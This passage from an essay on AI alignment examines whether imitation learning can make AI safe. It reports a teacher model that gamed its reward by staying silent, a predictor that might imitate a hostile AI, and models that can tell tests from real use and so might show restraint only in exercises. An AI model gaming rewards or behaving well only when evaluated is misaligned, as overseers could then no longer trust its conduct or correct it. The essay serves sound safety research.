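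In their experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned rewards when the student's replies sounded positive. It learned to stay silent, because the student then stayed silent too, and the scoring system rated silence as neutral. Under the looser of two limits, another language model rated the original teacher as better in 88.7% of comparisons. In theory, replacing the ordinary imitator with Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's cautious one would solve the problem, but no practical version of it exists yet.

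### Situations nobody has demonstrated

None of these replies supplies demonstrations of tasks beyond human ability. Asking a language model for such work can even change whom it imitates. Suppose the model assigns a 0.1% chance that humans would produce the requested work, and a 1% chance that a hostile AI already exists and would fake it. Given that the work exists, the odds are about ten to one that the AI wrote it, so the model predicts what a hostile AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that prediction can't safely provide anything beyond what some conceivable human society could do, and one option they discuss is asking for less advanced work.

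Asking a human doesn't solve this either. The essay *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* describes a hypothetical AI that is inventing nanotechnology and considers a plan involving "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". A learned imitation of its supervisor can't evaluate this plan, because the supervisor doesn't know what the words mean. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's guarantee would still hold, but it would ensure only that the system did what a confused person might do.

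Christiano's answer is to let people work with AI assistants and train the next system to imitate the pair. This extends the range of tasks people can demonstrate. But if an assistant relies on a spurious cue and the human doesn't notice, the next system learns from demonstrations that contain the same mistake.

Unusual power creates a gap in the demonstrations even when the task is easy. Cohen and Hutter observe that nobody has ever controlled all of humanity, so an imitator has no example of what anyone, even a decent person, would do with such control. Their claim that very few people would accept extinction is plausible, but it is a judgement about human nature, and it covers only the worst outcome.

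When people show restraint, they usually have moral reasons for it, and somebody could usually stop or punish them if they didn't. An imitator could learn to make its restraint depend on either one. This matters for a very powerful AI, which could still have moral reasons for restraint when nobody could stop or punish it. Histories of rulers whom nobody could stop provide some examples of how people act in that position, though many of those rulers are poor models. If a person's real reason for restraint was fear of punishment, even a perfect imitation of them would be dangerous, and the fault would lie in step 1.

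Developers could ask trustworthy people to act out such situations and train on the results. But every example of restraint under great power would come from an exercise, and a model could learn to show restraint only in exercises. Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that leading models can already tell artificial tests from real use.
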